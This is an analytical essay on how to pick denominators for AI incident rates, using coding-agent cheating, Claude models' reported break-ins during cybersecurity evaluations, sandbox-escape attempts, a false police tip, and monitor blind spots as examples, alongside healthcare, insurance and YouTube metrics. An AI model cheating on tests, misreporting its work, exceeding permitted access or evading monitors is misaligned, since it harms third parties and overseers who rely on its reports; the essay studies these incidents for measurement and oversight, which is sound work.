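People use coding agents to get work done, so the completed task is a natural unit for many of these agents. A company that needs 1,000 bugs fixed wants to know how many incidents that will involve, and probably doesn't care how many tokens or hours the agent uses. An agent's rate per task also doesn't fall just because it writes more or rise just because it finishes sooner. Tasks vary in size, but the company can report small and large ones separately.

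The flaw is that abandoned runs are left out. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 tasks and completes 800, with 8 events in the completed runs. Users stop the other 200 runs, often because of what the agent did, and those runs contain 20 events.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Events in completed tasks ÷ completed tasks | 1.0 per 100 |
| All events ÷ all runs | 2.8 per 100 |
| All events ÷ completed tasks | 3.5 per 100 |

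The first calculation leaves out most of the harm, and the agent's rate would even improve if it misbehaved so badly that users stopped it. The third includes every event and gives the company the number it needs for planning, about 35 events for every 1,000 bugs fixed. It also makes a less capable agent look worse, because that agent needs more attempts for each success. That's reasonable when choosing an agent for a job, but the resulting rate combines how often an agent misbehaves with how often it succeeds.

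SWE-chat has a similar flaw. If a developer discards everything the agent did, the session's log may never reach the public collection. Baumann and colleagues expect these missing sessions to make agents look more successful than they are. The missing sessions may also lower Zhang's rates, because a developer who discovers that an agent lied about its work has a good reason to discard that work.

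A similar selection affects rates per line of code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code that developers committed. It found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The committed line is a good unit for the software's owner, because discarded code can't endanger the software. It's less suitable for measuring how securely an agent writes code, since developers discard much of what the agent writes and may discard the worst of it.

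A rate per completed task also needs a rule for when a task is complete. If a task counts as complete whenever the agent says it is, an agent that overstates its progress adds unfinished tasks to its denominator and lowers its rate. An outside check, such as a set of tests, avoids that problem, but an agent can sometimes pass the tests by cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating was therefore involved in 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis also reports a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%. If that is the share of all runs in which a model cheated, more than half of the runs with cheating failed anyway, and a count limited to passes would miss them.

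Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with two lower figures from earlier audits. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The different denominators could explain the gap between those two figures. If about 9% of runs succeeded and all the cheating occurred in successful runs, 0.3% of logs would equal 3.4% of successes. But 3.4% and 37.1% are both shares of successful runs, so the gap between them must come from the models, the tasks, the instructions or how thoroughly the auditors looked.

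## Four Claude incidents: which transcripts belong in the denominator

Anthropic has published a count of serious incidents and the number of transcripts it searched for them, so outsiders can calculate a rate. But it searched several sets of transcripts, and the choice of set can change the rate by a factor of thousands.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which a Claude model got into a real organization's systems during a cybersecurity test. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with released versions of Claude.

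| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It cut off its own target by accident, tried eight times to abandon the task, and then broke into a third party's system |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used one company's leaked credentials |
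| Internal research model | 1 | It lost its target when the machine shut down, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognizing that the company was real |

Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Three rates from the same events

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs led to break-ins. In August, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 run in a batch of transcripts that the July review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It also built a simulated exercise to see how often its models would behave similarly.

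| Exposure | Runs with an event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity test runs with possible internet access | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in the wide search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated runs with Mythos 5 | about 123 of 150 | 82% |

Anthropic published the 82% as a rate, but not the other two, which come from dividing its counts.

The rate of 1 in 23,500 describes a class of tests, as Anthropic and its partners ran them over some months. It is the most useful of the three rates for someone planning to run thousands more of these tests with the same models and the same weaknesses in the test setup. It is a poor guide to ordinary use, such as the coding sessions Zhang graded, because few users ask Claude to attack anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests as unusually likely to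 produce this behavior because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

The 1 in 69 million rate counts every transcript in the wide search, most of which probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything. It might help someone estimate how many transcripts a similar search would have to cover to find one such run. The 82% rate is for predicting what Mythos 5 would do in a situation like the simulated one, and it's about 19,000 times the rate in the first row.

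### Runs with possible internet access

Breaking into a real company's system over the internet requires internet access, so the at-risk exposure is the set of runs that had it. The 141,006 runs approximate that set, because Anthropic chose them for having possible access and didn't report how many had it. The rate among runs with access would be 1 in 2,350 if one in ten had it, and 1 in 235 if one in 100 did. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the transcripts as "believed to involve internet access", which makes the denominator sound closer to the at-risk exposure than it is.

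The July review also left out some runs that did have access. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and noticed the missing batch only while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic didn't give the size of the batch. Including it would add one run to the numerator and an unknown number to the denominator. The rate would rise if the batch had fewer than about 23,500 transcripts and fall if it had more.

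Dividing all seven runs by 141,006, which gives 1 in 20,100, would be a mistake because the Opus 4.6 run wasn't among the 141,006. The calculation would include that run in the numerator but leave the rest of its batch out of the denominator.

### Access and a reason to use it

Internet access alone may not have been enough to cause these incidents. The Opus 4.6 model had made its target unreachable, the research model's target had shut down after 24 hours, and Opus 4.7 had searched for a long time without finding what it was looking for. The Mythos 5 case is less clear, since Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the exercise's intended solution. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to confirm that every exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for solutions outside the task's limits.

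A narrower denominator would therefore include only runs with both internet access and a blocked task. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs met both conditions, the rate would be 1 in 167. A company could lower its number of incidents by fixing broken exercises, even if its models stayed the same. The wider denominator is still appropriate for planning tests, because some exercises will break without anyone noticing.

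Run length matters too. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company, and the run ended after 2,074. With a limit of 1,500 actions, it would have counted as clean. Many cybersecurity tests may be much shorter, and if so, they add many runs to the denominator but little opportunity for such an incident.

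Agent-hours would account for some of this, but Anthropic hasn't published the total. If the 141,006 runs averaged half an hour, there was one affected run per 11,750 agent-hours. If they averaged five hours, there was one per 117,500. Agent-hours would also count an hour spent attacking the intended target the same as an hour spent looking for a way around a dead one, which is riskier.

### What the 481 million transcripts contain

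Anthropic describes the wide search as "an intentionally wide net". It included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with reinforcement learning environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Including all of these is sensible for a search, where an irrelevant transcript only takes a little computing time, but it makes the total a strange denominator for a rate.

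A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. If each run produced an average of five transcripts because of subagents, the 481 million transcripts would represent 96 million runs, and the rate would be 1 in 14 million runs. Reinforcement learning environments are practice tasks that a model attempts repeatedly during training. Doubling the amount of practice could add hundreds of millions of transcripts and nearly halve the rate without making any cybersecurity test safer, just as adding miles driven in an empty parking lot lowers a crash rate. Anthropic, however, was trying to find incidents, not to produce a low rate.

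Software first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Dividing seven by 9.2 million gives about 1 in 1.3 million. This isn't an at-risk rate, even though the filter removed transcripts with no sign of internet access, because a web address can appear in a transcript without the model being able to reach it, for example in a file it reads or on a simulated website. The 9.2 million depends mostly on the filter. A stricter filter that flagged half as many transcripts and still caught the seven runs would double the rate.

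Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began scanning 481 million transcripts, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is wrong to say that finding them required the scan. The scan is evidence that there weren't many more incidents.

The strength of that evidence depends on how many incidents the search would miss. It found all four known incidents again, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. When Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wide search may not have had this weakness,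 but any incident it missed would be counted in the denominator as a clean transcript.

The search also had a threshold for severity. Anthropic found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so seven isn't the total number of times Claude did something it shouldn't have on the internet.

### Four runs of one exercise

Four of the seven runs were by Opus 4.7, and all four repeated the same exercise against the same real company. These runs are clearly clustered because one unlucky choice of a fictional name made all of them possible. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left there.

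If the six runs in the July review were independent, a 95% interval for the rate would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Counting the four repeats as one incident leaves three incidents, a rate of 1 in 47,000, with an interval of about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. Even this wider interval may be too narrow, because the same company, Irregular, built the environments for all of the incidents, and those environments may share weaknesses.

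Grouping the repeats in the numerator but not in the denominator is also inconsistent. If the 141,006 runs came from 500 different exercises, then three of the 500 exercises led to an incident, or 1 in 167. That is the rate to use when deciding how carefully to check each new exercise. The number of runs still mattered to the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, because each of the four runs extracted credentials or data.

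We can't rank the models by their number of affected runs, because Anthropic didn't break down the 141,006 runs by model. Opus 4.7 had four affected runs and Mythos 5 had one. In the simulated exercise, where every model faced the same kind of scenario, Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 22% of runs and Mythos 5 in 82%.

### What the 82% measures

The simulated exercise combined elements of the real incidents with behavior from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The model could solve it only by going outside the stated limits. A run counted if the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. This definition is broader than the real incidents, which all involved unauthorized access.

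An AI auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behavior, so Anthropic expects the rates to be higher than in a fixed test. Anthropic also doesn't know how often an impossible task and unclear permission occur together in real use. The 82% is therefore like a valve's probability of failure on demand when the demand rate is unknown.

The high rate in simulation is compatible with the low rate in real tests if few real runs presented a similar temptation. At 22% per run, we would expect about four affected runs from 18 runs of Opus 4.7 in such conditions. This is only a rough illustration, because the auditor's pressure and the wider definition both raise the 22%.

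The rate given an opportunity also depends on the kind of opportunity. In another simulated scenario, Mythos 5 had ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish inside its sealed environment, and it tried to get out in 59% of runs. In a third scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the software platform Hugging Face, it never carried out the attack.

There is also a dispute over which harmful runs should count. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

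| Harmful runs that count | Share of all Mythos 5 runs |
|---|---|
| All of them | 82% |
| Only those in which it called the infrastructure real but the people bots or actors | about 20% |
| Only those in which it called both real | 0% |

Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world for this reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recommend treating runs in which the model calls its environment simulated as important evidence anyway. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The real incident involving Mythos 5 supports their view, since the model also wrongly called its environment simulated there, and excluding all such runs would have excluded the incident.

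### A test in which every run had access

The UK AI Security Institute's incident has a cleaner denominator. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, so nobody has to guess which runs were exposed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives the totals for all seven models as 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 of the actions from Mythos 5. If the 43 runs are among the 122, the figures break down as follows:

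| Models | Runs | Runs with an event | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 40 |
| Six others | 79 | 1 (1.3%) | 2.5 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 16 |

The 21% is about 4,900 times the 1 in 23,500 from Anthropic's July review. Guaranteed access and the choice of model explain some of the difference, but the definition of an event may matter just as much. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper as calling the agents' attempts unsuccessful. If no agent got into anyone's system, the institute had no events of the kind Anthropic counted in September. By the rule of three, zero events in 122 runs gives an upper bound of about 2.5%, so the true rate could be 1 in 23,500 or hundreds of times higher. The real uncertainty is larger because the 122 runs covered only two exercises.

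### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers four categories of milder cases: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching webpages. The report opens with these categories instead of a rate. Neither Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) nor Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the number of runs or transcripts needed to calculate a rate.

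Even without an exposure figure, the cases show that Claude does these things, under what circumstances, and how long an event can go unnoticed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. But without that figure, the cases can't show whether the behavior is rare, whether it is becoming more common, or which model is most prone to it. Anthropic describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact", which is a claim about severity, not frequency.

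The false tip also shows what a useful denominator would be. According to Bot Mutiny, Haiku 4.5's task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The at-risk exposure for this behavior is pages with a form the model could submit. Suppose it visited 200,000 pages, 10,000 of them had such a form, and it wrongly submitted 20 of those forms. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 for all pages but 1 in 500 for pages with a form. The second rate would be better for predicting its behavior on a website full of forms.

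Each of the other categories needs its own denominator. A model can get around a fee only if it encounters one, and it has a reason to use a link shortener only if its tool has blocked something. Dividing all the cases by all runs would give a rate that changes with the mix of tasks.

Until this summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Only the reviewed transcripts belong in the denominator, as with chatbot answers. A company that finds five cases in a random tenth of its transcripts can expect about 50 in total.

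Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these behaviors. While access is off, those evaluations add no at-risk exposure for actions on real websites, however many the company runs. If the next report has fewer cases, that won't be evidence that Claude behaves better.

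## Proposals for choosing and reporting a unit

A law could require companies to publish exposure figures, but the main incident-reporting laws seem to require reports only of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed these laws in May 2026, and none of the duties they describe includes a count of users, conversations or hours.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. Companies must also monitor their systems after release, which could include collecting usage data, but the Act doesn't specify how to analyze what they collect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.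 This probably delays their incident reports too. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

A law can require companies to report both the events and the exposure needed to calculate a rate. Abraham and colleagues note that California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, whereas the federal Standing General Order requires only crash reports. A similar law for other AI systems would first have to specify a unit of exposure.

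### Three denominators for one hospital

Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case and suggests three possible denominators. A model inference is any output of an AI system, whether or not a clinician sees it. An AI-assisted clinical decision is a recommendation to which a clinician responds. The third is a patient encounter in which any AI system is active. Suppose a hospital finds 60 cases in a year in which AI may have contributed to a patient's harm:

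| Denominator | Exposure in the year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference | 10 million | 6 per million |
| AI-assisted clinical decision | 100,000 | 6 per 10,000 |
| Patient encounter | 50,000 | 12 per 10,000 |

Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible, but doesn't say which party each one makes responsible. A plausible reading is that the software's maker is responsible for the rate per inference, the clinician and the software together for the rate per decision, and the hospital that chose where to use AI for the rate per encounter.

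The maker and the hospital can also change these denominators while the same 60 patients are harmed. If the maker's software recalculates every risk score twice as often, the rate per inference falls to 3 per million. If the hospital turns off half the recommendations because clinicians always dismiss them, the rate per decision doubles. If the hospital adds an AI scheduling tool to another 50,000 encounters, the rate per encounter halves.

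Changing the denominator may also require changing the numerator. Suppose 20 of the 60 harms occurred because the software failed to flag a sick patient. In those cases the software made no recommendation, so there was no AI-assisted decision, and the rate per decision should include only the other 40 harms. Software that made no recommendation in difficult cases would look safer by that measure.

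Encounters are the easiest of the three units to estimate from existing records. Hospitals could count decisions if their record systems marked which ones AI had informed, but most systems don't. Tracing a patient's harm to one of hundreds of inferences would take more documentation than current systems support. Santoro adds that even a perfect measurement of the rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a comparison with unassisted care.

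Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. If uninsured patients had 5,000 of the 50,000 encounters and 15 of the 60 harms, their rate would be 30 per 10,000, three times the rate of 10 for everyone else. The overall rate of 12 would not show this difference.

### Stating the exposure before comparing

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that starts with the claim someone wants to make rather than the data a company already has. The right-hand column applies its five requirements to an invented claim that coding agent A evades checks on its work less often than agent B.

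| What the contract has to state | For the claim about agents A and B |
|---|---|
| The capability, and an outcome that represents it | Respecting limits, measured by severe cases of merging code without permission |
| The exposure | Sessions in which the agent was able to merge code |
| The conditions the claim covers | Professional developers' projects over three months |
| How observations are generated, classified and made available | Whether the logs cover all sessions or only those that developers shared |
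| Data access, comparator, transparency and independence | Who holds the logs, how A's tasks match B's, and who can check the result |

The contract would have ruled out using Zhang's coding sessions to rank models, because each model worked on a different set of tasks. Lin and colleagues also recommend planning the evaluation before release, since a company may not be able to recover exposure data it never recorded.

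But the contract doesn't specify which exposure to use. One company could complete it with tokens and another with sessions, and their rates still wouldn't be comparable. Lin and colleagues describe the proposal as conceptual and leave open how well it would transfer from driving to other kinds of AI. They also suggest outside audits, because the company with the best exposure data usually has a stake in the result, as Waymo does with its mileage.

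Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a more detailed record for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Every rate has to name its exposure unit and denominator, and five quantities stay separate. Here they are for an invented agent that handles refunds:

| Quantity | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Total business exposure | 100,000 refund requests |
| AI-influenced exposure | 40,000 requests the agent helped decide |
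| Affected decisions | 400 with an error by the agent |
| Harmed decisions | 50 in which the error cost a customer money |
| Incremental loss | The loss beyond what would have occurred without the agent |

The agent's error rate is 1% among the requests it influenced and 0.4% among all requests. If each harmed customer lost $100, the total loss was $5,000. If human staff would have cost customers $3,000 on the same requests, the incremental loss was $2,000. The incremental loss addresses Santoro's point about causes, provided the company has good evidence for the $3,000 estimate.

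Srivastava also requires the evaluator to set the highest acceptable rate before the test, which should fix the unit too. Srivastava has demonstrated the method only on a synthetic example, and nobody has shown that it improves decisions.

### Separating growth in use from growth in hazard

Mengesha and colleagues propose that outsiders who have to estimate exposure start with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately and compare the trends. Their main example is again chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it, this time among Americans seeking support.

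| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Failures per conversation | 60% | 33% |

They classify this trend as "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per exposure fell. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they give that classification a 58.6% probability. The probability that exposure and risk per conversation were both rising is 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% is "unclassifiable".

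The estimates rest on less information than the table suggests. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all the main chatbots in every week of both years. Their "conversations" are therefore closer to affected user-weeks, and the method couldn't detect a change in how often people bring up suicide. To estimate failures, they used OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, so the failure rates of 60% and 33% are probably far too high for ordinary use.

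The direction of the trend is more reliable than the numbers. If the 0.15% were twice the true figure in both years, every conversation count would halve but the failure rates would stay the same. Errors that change over time wouldn't cancel this way.

Abraham and colleagues start from news reports of incidents. They correct for reporting delays, divide by a measure of exposure where they have one, and adjust for media attention. They then assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases based on news reports matched those based on California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced 9.7%. The kappa of 0.062 is this improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

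(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Both series in the comparison were counts, so a better denominator wouldn't have fixed this. The news database had at most four incidents a month and often none, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. In a separate analysis, Abraham and colleagues divided the news incidents by autonomous miles. The raw count was flat and the rate appeared to fall, but the decline could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.27).

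Reading the reports worked better than running statistics on the counts. From the reports, Abraham and colleagues could identify Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and exit. But they already knew the industry, and all three events were changes in exposure, not in how safely a car drove each mile.

Deepfakes have no usage record comparable to vehicle mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in incidents relative to this measure from March 2022. The result held when they changed how quickly the weight given to older stars declined. However, stars reflect programmers' interest rather than the number of deepfakes made, and one starred program could power a website with a million users.

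In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) average several exposure units instead of choosing one. Their usage index combines users, messages, tokens and business spending on AI. Their incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, and by 69% to 89% when they left out one data series at a time.

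Individual pairs of series varied more. News incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years, but OpenAI's moderation figures per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The moderation figures include harm that OpenAI prevented, so they aren't a count of failures. Trout and colleagues present the index as evidence of the direction of change, not of an absolute rate. A company can't predict how many incidents it will have by multiplying its own use by an average of users, tokens and dollars.

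### What insurers charge for

Insurers have to choose a unit, called an exposure base, before they can set a price. For car insurance, it is the car-year, which is one car covered for one year. BattleActs, a study guide for actuarial exams, lists three criteria for a good base: it should be proportional to expected loss, practical, and consistent with past use. Proportionality means that two car-years should have twice the expected loss of one, if everything else is equal.

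The first criterion resembles Strigini and Littlewood's search for a unit with a constant failure rate, but practicality can override it. In product liability insurance, the best base might be the number of products in use, but the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) points out that there is generally no way to count them. The same problem applies to an AI model that people can download and run on their own computers.

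Trout and colleagues report that company size and revenue are the typical measures of exposure. Both are easy to obtain but crude. Suppose two companies have equal revenue, but one makes 10,000 calls a year to an AI model and the other makes 10 million. If one call in a million leads to a $20,000 claim, their expected annual losses are $200 and $200,000. An insurer that charged by revenue alone would need about $100,100 from each to cover its claims. The first company would have little reason to buy the policy at that price, and if it didn't, the insurer would lose money on the second.

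Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure calls or tokens directly, much as some car insurers use devices that record driving. They note that reasoning models can use far more tokens for small gains in performance. A company that switched to such a model might pay ten times the premium to serve the same customers. The number of customer cases might be more nearly proportional to expected loss, but the insurer would need a reliable way to count them.

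Some insurers already use volume to set premiums. The premium for Munich Re's aiSure, which backs guarantees of an AI system's performance, rises with usage, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Testudo, a startup, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the customer's business and AI model provider. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing from records of an agent's actions, including how much damage a single step could do, and compares this with a flat premium for each product.

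Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* observes that insurers' approaches have little in common, so consistency with past use is not yet much help as a criterion.

### Counting views instead of uploads

Since 2021, YouTube has published a rate of exposure to harmful content called the violative view rate, which is the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube (2021) gave the rate as 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views.

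A rate per uploaded video would be very different, because it would give widely viewed videos no more weight than videos that nobody watched. In Google's *Transparency Report*, about 55% of removed videos had no views, and 1.27% had more than 10,000. If that top group averaged 50,000 views each, it would account for about 65% of all views of removed videos, even if every other video had the maximum for its range.

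To calculate the rate, Google samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, so the events and the exposure come from the same sample. This avoids a problem with counting removed videos, since that count can rise just because YouTube gets better at finding them. A chatbot company could similarly sample responses that reached users, leaving out those that a filter blocked.

Rarer events would need a much larger sample. If 0.16% to 0.18% is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have had to judge about 650,000 views. For a behavior that occurs in one response in 100,000, the same relative precision would take about 110 million responses. An AI grader might be able to read that many, but its false alarms could easily outnumber the real events.

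The rate also depends on YouTube's rules, so it can change even if the videos and their audiences stay the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase after YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in 2025.

YouTube didn't publish the total number of views of videos that broke its rules. The NZ Herald reported that these videos received 0.63% to 0.72% of views in late 2017, about four times their share three years later. If total views more than quadrupled over that period, they got more views in 2020 than in 2017 despite their smaller share.

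### One unit, several units or raw totals

A common unit would make it easier to compare companies and follow a rate over time, and it would keep each company from choosing the unit that makes it look best. But in the example of the chat assistant and the coding agent, choosing any single unit would have decided the ranking in advance. Insurers use different units for different kinds of coverage, such as car-years for cars and payroll for workers' compensation. AI companies could likewise agree on responses for chatbots and completed tasks for coding agents, though a product that does both would need two rates.

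Publishing rates in several units shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of unit. OpenAI's percentages of users and messages also revealed clustering that neither figure would have shown alone. The drawbacks are extra grading and more opportunities for confusion. A company that publishes three rates can also still emphasize the lowest one in its press release.

Raw totals would let readers calculate the rate they need, but exposure totals and a count of events aren't enough. Readers also need to know how many conversations and users the events affected. Suppose a company takes a random sample of users and grades everything they did in a month:

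| Unit | Number graded | Number with at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 160 |
| Conversations | 400,000 | 250 |
| Turns | 2 million | 400 |

If no turn contains more than one event, there are 20 events per 100,000 turns. Events affect 0.0625% of conversations and 0.16% of users in the month, and affected users average 2.5 events each. Without the right-hand column for conversations and users, a reader couldn't tell whether the 400 events involved 400 people or a few dozen.

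Companies may object that exposure totals reveal their sales or growth to competitors. The table above avoids most of this problem because it describes a sample, not the company's whole traffic. Readers can't use it to estimate the total number of events, but a company could show how that total changes by adding an index of use, with its first quarter set to 1. If the rate fell by 20% while the index rose from 1 to 1.5, the number of events rose by 20%. The company could also give the actual totals to a regulator or insurer in confidence. The objection is weaker for a company like OpenAI, which has already announced its number of weekly users.

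Privacy is a greater concern for counts of affected users, because counting them requires linking conversations to accounts. The company can do this internally and publish only the totals. Detailed breakdowns are riskier, because a table of suicidal conversations by age, region and occupation might contain a group with only one person. The company could merge small groups, but that would also hide some of the differences Santoro wants to reveal.

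It is harder to prevent companies from picking the unit that makes their product look best, since the rate can be accurate in every unit. In the two-product example, the coding agent's maker could truthfully advertise its rate per token while the chat assistant's maker advertised its rate per conversation. Choosing the unit before anyone sees the results would help, as would keeping the same unit from one release to the next. If a company has a good reason to switch, it can publish the rate in both units for at least one reporting period.

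Google made such a switch in 2025, when, according to its list of changes, it began counting a terminated YouTube channel only once in a reporting period, even if the channel had broken several rules. A reader who missed that note could mistake a drop in the count for better behavior. Publishing both counts for the same quarter would show how much of the drop came from the new method.
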